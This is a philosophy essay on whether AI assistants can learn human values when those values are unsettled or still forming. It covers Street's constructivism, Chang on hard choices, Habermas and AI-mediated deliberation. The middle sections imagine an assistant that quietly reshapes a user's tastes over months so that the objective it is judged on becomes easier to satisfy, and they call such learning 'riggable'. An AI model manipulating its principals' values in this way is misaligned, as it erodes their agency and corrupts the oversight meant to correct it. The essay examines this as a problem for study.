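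Street's own argument against realism starts from how people came to hold their values. Natural selection has heavily influenced what people value, since ancestors who saw a reason to protect their children left more descendants than any who saw a reason to attack them. If this process had nothing to do with independent evaluative truths, our judgments would match those truths only by remarkable luck. A realist could reply that evolution favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, but Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler explanation that certain judgments helped people survive and reproduce. The problem does not arise if values depend on attitudes, because there are then no independent truths for our judgments to match.

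### Conclusions nobody has drawn

The easiest case for a machine is one where Mara's judgments already imply an answer she hasn't noticed. Street's example, as Berker sets it out, is someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that flying is the only way to do it. This person has a reason to get on a plane, whether or not she knows it.

Suppose Mara is already convinced that she must do whatever it takes to keep the village library open. She doesn't know that the council will close it unless someone joins the relevant committee and objects, or that nobody else is willing to. She therefore has a reason to take up local politics, although she truthfully says she has no preference. The assistant can discover this reason by reading the council's agenda. Its uncertainty is about a definite fact, as the learning framework requires, but Mara doesn't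 know that fact, so an assistant that asked her and took "no preference" as the truth would miss it.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a different way for values to exist before anyone has thought about them. He represents a value as an outcome together with a number, which is how the person would judge the outcome if she encountered it. He has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because the cousin presumably cares about staying healthy. De Font-Reaulx thinks that an AI could use this kind of inference to learn many values that people never get a chance to show in their behaviour.

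His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference she expects o to make to some other outcome xᵢ that she cares about. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected value is −10 with the vaccine and −30 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 20 to her. If she thought the vaccine did nothing, being vaccinated would be worth 0.

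The formula resembles Street's account, but the two can give different answers because the formula uses the person's beliefs and Street's account uses the facts. For example, a smoker might wrongly think that smoking hardly affects his health, and would quit if he knew better. Under the formula he values smoking, but under Street's account his concern for his health gives him a reason to stop. De Font-Reaulx raises this example himself and leaves open whether an AI should help the man smoke.

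They can also differ about r(o), because what a person would value for its own sake needn't follow from anything she judges now. Suppose Mara has never smelled turpentine. She might be disposed to love the smell or to find it unbearable, and her present judgments needn't imply either. Her disposition is still a fact about her today. If she also judges, as most people do, that she has reason to do things she would enjoy, then this disposition is one of the ordinary facts from which her reasons follow, and Street can count it too.

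The phrase "if she encountered it" is a weak point in the definition. Mara might encounter painting through a patient teacher or through a roomful of people who are much better than she is. If she would judge painting the same way in both cases, she has one disposition, and the assistant can try to predict it. If she would love painting after the first and dislike it after the second, she has two dispositions, and the definition doesn't determine which is her value, so whoever arranges her first encounter does.

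### When the standpoint gives no answer

Sometimes a person's judgments don't settle which option she has a reason to choose. Levy (2019), in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, spells out the rule that Street uses in the Rome case: if a person ought to achieve some end, and something is a necessary means to it, she has a reason to take that means. The rule doesn't cover means that are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Mara judges only that she ought to do something worthwhile with her retirement. She can't do that without taking up some project, so she has a reason to take one up. Painting or politics would do, but neither is necessary, so the rule doesn't give her a reason for either one in particular. People can reach most of their ends in more than one way, so gaps like this should be very common.

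Street could try to fill the gap by extending the rule to sufficient means. Levy objects that killing yourself is a sufficient means of ending your hunger, so anyone who ought to stop being hungry would have a reason to kill themselves. Philosophers who defend the extended rule reply that this reason exists but is so weak that mentioning it sounds false. But most people are deeply convinced that they have no such reason, and Street's theory is supposed to give deep convictions priority, so it would be odd for the theory to reject this one in favor of a reason that hardly counts.

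Levy's own problem case is a customer in a café who judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. According to Street, nobody can genuinely make both judgments with a clear head, so the customer has made neither. She therefore seems to have no reason to order either dish, even though she recognises that both are tasty, filling and cheap. Levy thinks it is much more plausible that she has some reason to order each, but concedes that anyone this confused is probably unusual. Mara's situation is more ordinary, because she has too few judgments rather than contradictory ones.

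Street says more about less direct conflicts. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street gives priority to whichever judgment is more deeply Beth's own, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how close it is to the centre of her web of judgments. Her judgment about living a long and healthy life is the deeper one, so she should not eat the chili.

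Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) describes two other ways Street deals with conflicts. People often have implicit judgments about how to trade one value off against another, and these may settle the matter. If they don't, Street accepts that the dilemma is genuine, but only reluctantly, because many apparent dilemmas come from a lack of knowledge. It seems that a machine should also check whether it has missed something like the library before it concludes that nothing favours painting over politics.

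It's doubtful whether Street is entitled to the rule about depth. She wanted all her rules to follow from what judging is, but Greif points out that someone who puts a mild enjoyment of smoking ahead of a strong concern for his health is still making judgments, however foolish. Berker argues that identifying a person with her deepest judgments requires a value assumption of its own. The rule is also vague. Greif asks how it applies to a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with many individually weaker values, such as her religious commitments and her fear of rejection, and the theory has no method for adding these up. Without some rule about priority, a person's reasons would depend on the order in which she considered her judgments, and Street herself says there would then be no fact of the matter about what her reasons are. Engineers could program a rule about depth into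 a machine, but they would have to choose the weights themselves.

Street allows that a person whose reasons run out can make what she calls a radical choice, which is a choice for no reason whatsoever. A person may need radical choice to get out of a dilemma, and it may also be involved in valuing anything in the first place. If Mara chooses politics this way, she isn't making a mistake or revealing a preference she already had, although a machine that models people as acting on a fixed θ would treat her choice as evidence of such a preference. A few months later, she may have made promises and friends on the council that give her reasons to carry on. The machine's belief that she should do politics would then be true, but only because of what happened after she chose.

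### A standpoint can change

Even when Mara's standpoint settles the question, it may not settle it the same way next year. Let S_t be her standpoint at time t, F the relevant ordinary facts, and C(S_t, F) the claims about her reasons that follow from them. C(S_t, F) may contain a definite answer at every moment, but Street's theory doesn't require that answer to stay the same. Greif quotes Street as accepting that if someone's values were radically different, their reasons would be, or would become, radically different too.

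In the earlier example where Mara cares about the library, she has most reason on Monday to take up politics. Her assistant is better at buying paint than at lobbying, and it spends the next six months choosing her reading and her company so that she gradually stops caring about the library and becomes absorbed in colour. It never tells her anything false. By winter, it is true that she has most reason to paint, just as it was true on Monday that she had most reason to go into politics, so she hasn't been wrong at any point. A realist who thought that the library mattered regardless of Mara's opinion could say that she no longer recognises something that matters. Street can't say this unless something in Mara's standpoint in winter still supports it.

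So even if there is a fact today about Mara's reasons, a machine may still be able to influence its objective. Whether it can depends on which date the objective refers to. If the assistant's objective is whatever followed from Mara's standpoint and the facts on Monday, its learning is uninfluenceable, because nothing it does later can change what she valued on Monday. If its objective is whatever follows from her standpoint when the assistant is finally judged, its learning is riggable. Street's theory implies an answer for each date, but not which date a machine should use.

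Choosing Monday doesn't entirely solve the problem, because people usually think their later wishes matter. Monday's Mara may well judge that in winter the assistant should help her with whatever she wants then. If so, serving Monday's Mara faithfully means serving winter's Mara, and the assistant again has something to gain by changing her.

Mara's present standpoint can also count against this. Street has discussed Derek Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Philosophy Etc's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street says this man's stages would effectively be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday one suffer. Mara's stages could be at war too. If she judges on Monday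 that nobody should steer her tastes for their own convenience, she has a reason to switch off an assistant that is about to do it, and the assistant could learn this by asking her. By winter, the assistant may have changed that judgment along with her others.

### How much room is left for error

Greif thinks these features count against the theory. One of his objections is that it leaves people less room to be wrong about their reasons than Street supposes. Street gives the example of Alex, a smoker who wants to accomplish certain projects in his seventies and may therefore be underestimating how much his future health matters to him. Greif imagines that Alex understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and decides to smoke indefinitely. Alex could be making the mistake Street describes, or he could have changed his values, in which case he isn't making a mistake. Greif finds nothing in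 the theory that distinguishes the two cases. If there is no difference, the only errors left are about ordinary facts.

Street could reply that a standpoint includes much more than one decision. If Alex goes on saving for the boat he wants to sail at 75, and still worries about his cough, then he still holds judgments that count against smoking, and he is still wrong by his own standards. If he has given all that up, he really has changed, and Street can accept that he is no longer making a mistake. The two cases do differ, though it may take years of observation to tell them apart. A machine would have the same trouble. If Mara skips three council meetings, the assistant can't tell whether she has lapsed or changed her mind without an assumption connecting behaviour with values, which Armstrong calls a bridging law. An assistant that can help more easily with painting may score better if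 it treats every lapse as a change of mind.

Greif also raises an objection about regret, adapted from the philosopher Gary Jaeger. Suppose Alex used to belong to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. Greif argues that Alex's regret is correct only if he had conclusive reason not to be a member at the time. Perhaps he did, if he was misinformed about other races, or if he already valued kindness and equality and was suppressing it. But if Alex had his facts right and was a racist at heart, Street's theory implies that he had no such reason, so his regret is a mistake. Greif thinks the same applies to the future. Someone whose standpoint is going to change radically can't correctly assess the person she will be, or whether she wants to become that person. He calls this evaluative shortsightedness. Greif suggests constructivists could reply that regret expresses a person's present values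 and isn't really about the past, but he thinks they would then have to explain why it seems to be.

A better reply is to reject the claim that Alex's regret is correct only if his younger self had a reason, by his own lights, to stay away from the Klan. Alex can judge now that the Klan terrorised people and that his part in it was dreadful, and his present standpoint can give him reason to regret that past and make amends. The reply works even better for the future, because people decide now whether to become a certain kind of person, for reasons they have now. Mara can have excellent reasons to refuse six months of persuasion, even if she would be delighted with it afterwards.

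The reply doesn't show that the young racist was mistaken about his own reasons, or that winter's Mara would be. James Lenman, another constructivist in the Humean tradition, tries to establish more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people can't deliberate at all unless they integrate their commitments over time, and he rules out torture for fun by appealing to what a community of selves would accept when they deliberate together. This might limit how far a person's later values could depart from her earlier ones without error. But Lenman uses constructivism to justify moral claims and a different theory, expressivism, to explain what those claims are, so Street couldn't adopt his answer without changing her view.

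Greif's last objection, "wrong makes right", comes closest to the problem with machines. He imagines someone with five judgments, J₁ to J₅. The first three withstand scrutiny, and two more that she hasn't thought of, J₆ and J₇, also follow. She then makes some mistakes in her reasoning, drops J₁ and J₂, and adopts a new judgment, J₈. J₄, J₅, J₈ and a further judgment, J₉, follow from her new standpoint. None of these four was correct before her mistakes. Greif finds it hard to take morality seriously if what a person ought to do can depend on her mistakes. A machine could deliberately lead someone into such mistakes with a few bad arguments.

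Street can say that each step was an error when the person took it, and that most people don't want to hold values because of a bad argument. Someone who still feels this way has a reason to reconsider when they learn how they came to drop J₁. But Street can't say that a value is defective just because something other than good reasoning produced it. Natural selection isn't good reasoning either, and Street thinks antirealism's ability to reconcile evaluative truth with the non-rational causes of our values counts in its favour. On her view, values that a machine has produced can be defective only by the standards of the person who holds them.

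### Which versions leave something to learn

A machine can be uncertain about an objective only if there is some fact to be uncertain about. An assistance game with a static θ also requires that the machine can't change this fact. Some constructivist views meet both conditions, some meet only the first, and some meet neither.

| View | Is there a fact now? | Could a machine change it by changing Mara? |
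|---|---|---|
| What people would agree to under ideal conditions | Yes, if the conditions allow only one result | No, unless the conditions include her present values |
| Korsgaard on the value of humanity | Yes, if her argument works | No |
| Korsgaard on practical identities | Only for identities Mara already endorses | Yes |
| Street, with the objective tied to a past date | Yes, wherever Mara's judgments settled the question | No |
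| Street, with the objective following Mara's current standpoint | Yes, wherever her judgments settle the question | Yes |
| Street on radical choice | No, until Mara has chosen | Yes, by influencing what she chooses |

Constructivism itself is therefore compatible with objective uncertainty. Korsgaard's central argument would give a machine something more stable to learn than most people's preferences, although the machine could learn it by studying the argument, without watching Mara. The difficulty comes from the gaps and from the way standpoints change, and it is greatest for Street's view.

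The gaps also affect how an engineer should write the prior. Mara's assistant split all of its prior probability between painting and politics, so it can never learn that her standpoint favours neither, however often she says so.

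## Accounts on which deliberation makes the value

When Mara's judgments favour neither painting nor politics, Street's constructivism gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Several other philosophers think she can still reason her way to an answer, but that the answer depends on the reasoning she actually does. They disagree about what she has at the start, and so about how much an assistant could learn before she reasons.

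### From competing impulses to an aim

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that deliberation begins when a person's usual habits stop working. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he calls deliberation a "dramatic rehearsal", in which the person imagines what would happen if she followed each of her competing habits and impulses. The imagined results affect her much as real ones would. They can strengthen one impulse, weaken another, or stir up a third that had been inactive. She has chosen once some combination of these habits and impulses meets no further obstacle and she starts to act.

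On Dewey's account, Mara begins with too many preferences rather than none, and choice is "the emergence of a unified preference out of competing preferences". When she truthfully says she has no preference, she may want company, want to make something with her hands, and want to be useful, with no one desire strong enough to settle the choice. For Dewey, a reasonable choice changes the impulses it combines. Mara might decide to organise a mural for the village hall. An assistant with a prior over painting and politics cannot represent that option.

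Aims also come out of activity. In a later chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey points out that people threw and shot first, noticed the results, and then set up targets to make shooting more interesting. A wish becomes an aim only when someone works out how to achieve it. People had always dreamed of flying, but they could aim at it only after studying how birds, which are heavier than air, stay up.

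The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates the view with someone who learns that ice cream gives her a stomach ache. She considers taking pills, giving up ice cream, or switching to a lactose-free kind, and comes to want the lactose-free kind, which she had never wanted before. Her judgment has produced a new desire. On this view, a value judgment is roughly a hypothesis of the form "try it, you'll like it", which she can test by acting on the new desire.

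A machine can have a credence in a hypothesis like that, and Dewey's psychology doesn't rule out a predictor good enough to know how Mara's deliberation will end. But the predictor would have to know which scenes she will imagine, and an assistant that describes her options to her supplies some of those scenes.

### Making a vague end definite

Some ends are too vague to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the examples of wanting to succeed in a career and wanting to be loyal to friends. People with these ends often aren't clear what success or loyalty requires. Until they are, they can't choose the best means or rank the possible outcomes, and a reward function needs such a ranking.

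Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper *Deliberation is of Ends* opposes the usual view that people deliberate only about means. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him among those who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. In 1975, David Wiggins gave the example of someone who wants an interesting holiday. Deciding what would count as one is harder than booking the train.

Henry Richardson developed this into a theory. *Specifying ends* (Richardson 1994) presents specification as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to looking for means to an end. Specification is possible because the ends people start with are not absolute, meaning they needn't cover every possible act. A specification adds detail about what, when, how or for whom, while remaining a version of the original end. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson considers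 how to do this without being arbitrary, and answers that a good specification fits the person's other ends.

Suppose Mara wants to do something worthwhile with her retirement. She could specify this as helping to keep the village going, which favors politics, or as getting good at something difficult, which favors painting. If she has also promised to look after her grandchildren every evening, and the council meets in the evening, only the second fits. A machine given her ends could work this out before she did, and deliberating would only make her aware of it. But if both specifications fit equally well, both are acceptable. The machine can list them and perhaps predict which one she will adopt, but she isn't committed to either until she adopts it. An assistant that needs a complete ranking before then has to choose a specification for her.

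Humeans object that nobody has given clear criteria for success in this kind of reasoning, so it may not be reasoning at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that it's hard to see how else people could clarify their most important ends. The objection is stronger when several specifications fit, because then the standard of fit can't settle which to choose, and what looks like reasoning could be Street's radical choice.

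### Aiming at a value one does not have yet

A person may also want to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) she thinks it raises a puzzle. If the new value is continuous with the person's existing values, she isn't really changing, but if it isn't, it's hard to see how the change could be her own work.

According to the publisher's description of Callard's *Aspiration*, her solution is that aspirants act on proleptic reasons, which they acknowledge to be defective versions of reasons they expect to grasp later. Suppose Mara joins a watercolour class to get out of the house and because a friend she admires loves painting. She knows these are poor reasons to spend an hour looking at a grey sky, but she expects to find better ones by doing it. Aspirants have to keep working at the change, and The Philosophers'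 Magazine's review of the book contrasts this with theories on which a person makes one decision to be changed and the change then unfolds by itself.

Mara wants to find out what her friend sees in painting, which is different from an ordinary desire to become someone who loves painting. An assistant could learn that ordinary desire today and put it in her reward function. But if a pill would make her love painting by tomorrow, the assistant would then have a strong reason to offer it. Mara could sensibly refuse, because the pill might give her the enthusiasm without the understanding.

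On Callard's account, therefore, a machine could learn at the start which value Mara is trying to acquire. A perfect predictor could also predict whether she will succeed. But telling her the prediction wouldn't show her what is good about painting, just as telling a student that she will understand a proof by June doesn't make her understand it now.

### Commitment when neither option is better

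Ruth Chang's account applies when a person understands her options and her reasons still don't settle the matter. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she asks the reader to imagine tasting a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, neither of which tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the original pie and the sorbet had been equally good, any improvement to the pie would have put it ahead, so they weren't equally good.

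Chang says the two desserts are "on a par". Options on a par are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but so different in kind that none of "better", "worse" and "equal" applies. She argues that this is not ignorance about which one applies, because people are the authority on what tastes better to them right now. The same goes for a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

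No single reward function can reproduce these judgments. If neither painting nor politics is better for Mara, the function has to give them equal rewards, say 10 each. A free studio improves painting, so it raises the reward for painting to perhaps 11. Painting with the studio then beats politics, but Mara denies that it is better. Uncertainty about the objective doesn't help by itself. If the assistant thinks painting is equally likely to be worth 12 or 8, and politics is worth 10, both average 10, so an assistant that acts at once will still choose painting when the studio is added.

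Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the will, such as the pleasure a project would bring, from will-based reasons, which come from commitment. When given reasons are on a par, a person can put herself behind some feature of one option, and this creates a new reason for it. If Mara commits to keeping the village going, she can make it true that she has most reason to go into politics. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) compares this with love. Before you commit to Harry, you may have no special reason to give him a kidney, and afterwards you may have one. Unlike a promise, the commitment doesn't require Harry to know about it, and it needn't be conscious.

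A person can also drift, for example into law because her parents would like it. Chang thinks drifting is rational too, though it creates no will-based reason. This seems hard to reconcile with her claim in *Human in the Loop!* that it is never intrinsically permissible to settle a hard choice by flipping a coin. Someone who follows the path of least resistance seems to settle the choice by something just as irrelevant as a coin flip. Chang could answer that flipping a coin means treating the options as equal when they aren't, but the drifter doesn't seem to respect that difference much either.

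A more general worry is that people can't create reasons just by adopting ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls creating reasons this way bootstrapping and reports that philosophers widely find it implausible. If it worked without limits, a person could give herself a reason to do something pointless or cruel by deciding to do it. Chang rules out the worst cases by holding that commitment creates a decisive reason only where the given reasons are already on a par, and Mara has good reasons for both of her projects. It's less clear how much a commitment can weigh if, as Chang allows, Mara can drop it a moment later. A sceptic could say that the new reasons all come from the promises and friendships that follow, as they can after one of Street's radical choices.

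In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) argues that people create their commitments in choosing, so observing their behaviour won't reveal exactly what those commitments are. For example, Mara would turn up to the same council meetings whether she had committed to politics or drifted into it. Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) agrees that agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify such choices, but argues that putting a human in the loop isn't enough in many settings.

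### Is a predictable result already a fact?

Suppose an assistant can predict Mara perfectly, and in January it predicts that she will commit to politics in March. On these accounts, it doesn't follow that there was already a fact about her preference in January, which she only discovers by deliberating.

Although there is a fact in January about what she will do in March, it doesn't follow that she already has most reason to go into politics. Similarly, someone who knows his neighbour will agree tomorrow to lend him her car doesn't have her permission to drive it today. Chang made a similar point in a 2025 talk. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she accepts that machines can predict how people would commit, but thinks human and machine values will diverge if people never actually commit. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares such a machine to well-meaning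 parents. The career they have in mind for their child may be as good as any other, but a child who always takes their choice gives up some of her agency.

An assistant can still learn Mara's commitment by treating her March commitment as θ, waiting for it, and doing nothing irreversible in the meantime. But if it acts on its prediction in January, filing her nomination papers and filling her diary with meetings, she may never sit down and decide. The prediction was that she would commit if she had the chance to decide, and acting early could take away that chance.

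Telling Mara the prediction can also change the result. Suppose she tends to believe forecasts about herself, so she will choose whichever of politics or painting she is told she will choose. Either forecast would come true, and the predictor decides which one she hears. Her choice can also be influenced without a forecast if it depends on which option she thinks about first or whom she talks to. A perfect predictor then knows one result for each way the conversation could go, and its learning is no longer uninfluenceable.

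### Agreement that people have to reach

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas treats discussion as part of what justifies a moral norm. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, published in German in 1983, he holds that a norm is valid only if it meets, "or could meet", with the approval of everyone affected, as participants in a practical discussion. Anyone may question any claim or express any need, and participants should yield only to the better argument. Habermas thought that nobody could test a norm this way alone, whereas Rawls's readers can work alone when they imagine choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. One of his reasons is that people may misdescribe their own interests, so others have to be able to challenge the description.

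Suppose Mara's village can afford either to keep the library open or to repair the village's flood drains. Before the meeting, each resident has some arguments and an understanding of his or her own interests. A man who says he needs the library for the books may realise, when someone offers him a delivery service, that what he would miss is the company. The discussion changes what the residents have to agree about, as well as whether they agree.

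If the words "or could meet" mean it's enough that the residents could agree, then a machine that accurately simulated their meeting could give the valid answer without the meeting taking place. Habermas's demand for a real discussion would then be a safeguard against bad simulations, and it would matter less as the simulations improved. On a stricter reading, the residents owe each other a justification, and predicting that a neighbour would accept it is no substitute for giving it to her. The difficulty with this reading is that real meetings are short and confident people dominate them. The agreement that residents actually reach may therefore fall well short of Habermas's conditions, and perhaps only a simulated agreement would meet them.

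Many deliberative democrats apply the idea to political decisions in general. Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that a decision gets its legitimacy from the process in which people form their wills, and that adding up the wills they already have is not enough. On this view, a vote taken before people deliberate may not measure what should decide the matter. Robert Goodin has argued that much of deliberation can happen inside each person, who imagines the positions of people who aren't there. Ralston finds the same virtues in this as in Dewey's theory, including imaginative rehearsal and taking on other people's roles. If imagining one's neighbours can partly replace a discussion with them, it's harder to dismiss a good simulation of them completely, although in Goodin's version the person who imagines them is still the one who changes her mind.

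### What happens when people deliberate

Deliberative polls test whether discussion changes what people say they want. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the method. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. For America in One Room, in September 2019, the organisers brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. A control group of about 800 answered the same questions without attending.

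Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported the results in 2021 in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, and the changes were much larger than in the control group. Among Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come legally fell from about 79% to 40%. In a follow-up published in 2024, the researchers found that participants' voting a year after the event also differed from the control group's.

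The control group makes it unlikely that that week's news caused the change, but it doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials, the experts or the trip itself. The numbers also don't establish that deliberation created new values. A Republican who already cared about both the law and the economy might have learned something about farm labour and drawn a different conclusion. On Street's view, she would have discovered what her values already implied. The poll is good evidence that people's answers before deliberation are a poor guide to their answers after it.

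Fishkin treats the result of a deliberative poll as an estimate of what the whole public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to deliberate. A machine could in principle make that estimate too. For Manin, though, the millions who did not take part have not formed their wills at all.

### A machine that writes the group's view

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that mediates group discussion. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank these and write criticisms of the winner, and the machine produces revised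 drafts for a final vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. When ordinary participants acted as mediators and wrote competing statements from the same opinions, group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher after the process. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

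The system used a language model from 2022. A later study by Fishkin and colleagues, *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), examined an online deliberation about climate and energy with nearly a thousand participants and a control group. An automated moderator managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet members to talk. No machine wrote statements for the participants, but their opinions still changed substantially. In a 2025 survey experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch with 1,850 people in Germany, respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, and expected it to be worse. If those people stay away, using AI affects whose views get discussed.

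The 2025 paper *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, by Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, bears most directly on prediction. They trained language models to stand in for individual people in the same kind of consensus-finding process, aiming for the outcome it would have given if the people had taken part, and found this feasible. If a group's view is simply whatever discussion would produce, such models could eventually replace the discussion. On the stricter reading of Habermas, and on Chang's view, Mara would still not be a party to the result, even if a model wrote her criticism correctly.

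It's hard to tell whether the Habermas Machine reports a shared view or helps to make one. The participants supply the opinions, criticise the draft and cast the votes, so the statement can't stray far from what they think. Tessler and colleagues also found that successful statements incorporated dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's. But the group had no statement to agree on until the machine wrote its drafts. Many different statements might have won the group's support, and the machine selected a few by predicting what people would endorse. The participants' views then moved closer together after they read the drafts. A human chair who drafts a compromise does the same, so this is no objection to using the machine, but it means the final vote is not an independent check on whether the group already shared the view.

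An experiment could distinguish between the two possibilities. Researchers could take two statements that the machine expects a group to like equally, show one to half the members and the other to the rest, and then ask everyone's opinion. If both halves ended up with the same opinion, the statements probably described a view that the members were already moving towards. If each half moved towards the statement it had read, the machine's choice of statement would have helped to determine what the group thinks.

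## Whether probabilities apply to what is not yet settled

If a group has no shared view until someone drafts one, or Mara has no preference until she commits to a project, it's unclear what a machine's prior is about. Spizzirri (2026) raises this as an objection to assistance games in *The Specification Trap*. Spizzirri argues that being unsure which utility function (here called a reward function) a person has differs from being unsure whether she has one, and that assistance games can't represent the second kind of doubt because they assume the function exists.

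### Which reward function, or whether there is one

Spizzirri bases the objection on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A reward function ranks any two outcomes, so if Berlin is right, no such function can be the true one. According to Spizzirri, "there is no right weighting to know", so a content moderator balancing free expression against users' safety would be mistaken to think she just hasn't found the correct weights yet.

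The obvious repair is to add "she has no reward function" to the machine's list of hypotheses. Suppose Mara's assistant gives a credence of 0.5 to painting being the right project, 0.3 to politics, and 0.2 to her having no reward function. If it acts at once and picks painting, the expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × ?

The last hypothesis assigns no payoffs, so nothing can fill the gap. Entering 0 makes painting worth 5, but this amounts to claiming that Mara would get nothing out of painting. Entering 10 makes it worth 7 and amounts to claiming that painting would suit her perfectly. Both are claims about a reward function that she doesn't have on this hypothesis. The assistant could also drop the hypothesis and rescale the other two credences to 0.625 and 0.375, which makes painting worth 6.25. But it would then be acting as if it had ruled out the possibility that Mara has no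 reward function.

The 0.2 itself makes sense, because Mara either has a reward function or she doesn't, and the assistant can be unsure which. It could learn about this if it had a model of how people without a reward function behave, but it would still need some other rule for acting on what it learned.

Good evidence would also be hard to find. Wang points out that behaviour rarely shows whether a person finds two options incommensurable, finds them equal, or is unsure how they compare. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona could be in any of these positions. A survey could offer both "incommensurable" and "equal" as answers, but respondents would have to know which applied to them. Chang's trick of slightly improving one option helps a little, since a free studio should break an exact tie. But a person who stays undecided might find the options incommensurable or might merely be unsure.

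Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) starts from a similar problem and recommends more uncertainty. Ethicists have proved that no formal rule for how good an outcome is for a population can satisfy certain strong intuitions all at once. Eckersley converts these proofs into theorems about uncertainty, with lower bounds on how much uncertainty they imply, and argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Spizzirri's objection seems to apply here too. If every candidate function violates some intuition that people are right to hold, a machine that spreads its credence over the candidates isn't unsure which one is correct, because none of them is. Spreading its credence may still make the machine more cautious, which could be reason enough to do it.

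A person might lack a reward function because her values have no common scale, which is the case Spizzirri argues from. She might also lack one because she hasn't formed the relevant values yet, like Mara three weeks into her retirement. Probability is more likely to apply in Mara's case, because people routinely give odds on things that haven't happened.

### Odds on a sea battle

Aristotle asked how to interpret the statements "Tomorrow there will be a sea-battle" and "Tomorrow there will not be a sea-battle", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* words them. On one standard reading, he accepts that there must either be a battle or not, but denies that either statement is true today. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* (Williams, 2008) quotes a passage in which he also says that one of them may be "more likely to be true than the other".

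These ideas are hard to combine. Williams supposes that credences should be as close as possible to the truth, so the ideal credence is 1 in a true statement and 0 in one that isn't true. If neither of Aristotle's statements is true today, the ideal credence in each is 0. Williams also derives this result from the principle that the conclusion of a valid argument should never be less probable than its premise. Yet the credence that there will either be a battle or not should be 1, because this is a truth of logic.

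He thinks this is absurd for future events. When someone has just tossed a fair coin, the sensible credence in heads is one half, whether or not anything has settled how it will land. Without such credences, we also couldn't explain ordinary bets. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if ten tosses of a coin all land heads, and another pays £1 if at least one lands tails. The first is worth about a tenth of a penny and the second nearly £1. If the credence in both outcomes is 0, both tickets have an expected value of 0, and there is no reason to prefer the second.

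Williams concludes that if the future is open, this can't be because statements about it are neither true nor false. Other accounts of an open future allow us to assign probabilities to it. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron hold that statements about the future are already true or false, although it is unsettled which, and that ordinary uncertainty about them is appropriate. In *Credible Futures*, Iacona and Iaquinto separate what is true about the future from what it is reasonable to believe about it. They model both with branching futures and reduce reasonable belief to probability. On either account, an admiral can give a 70% chance of a battle tomorrow without implying that the outcome is already settled.

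So a machine can be uncertain about at least some values that don't exist yet. "On 1 April, Mara will prefer politics" is like the statement about the sea battle. A credence of 0.4 in it makes sense today, even if nothing about Mara or the world has settled it yet. A bookmaker could take bets on it now and pay out in April.

"Mara prefers politics today" is a different statement. If she has no preference, both this and "Mara prefers painting today" are false, and an assistant with this information should give each a credence of 0. The two credences needn't add up to 1, because neither statement is the negation of the other.

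### When no later event will settle it

Some questions about value have no date on which they will be settled. Suppose painting would let Mara make beautiful things, politics would let her help the village, and no fact determines how much of one is worth how much of the other. Then it's unclear whether "painting is the better project for her" is true, and waiting won't make it clearer.

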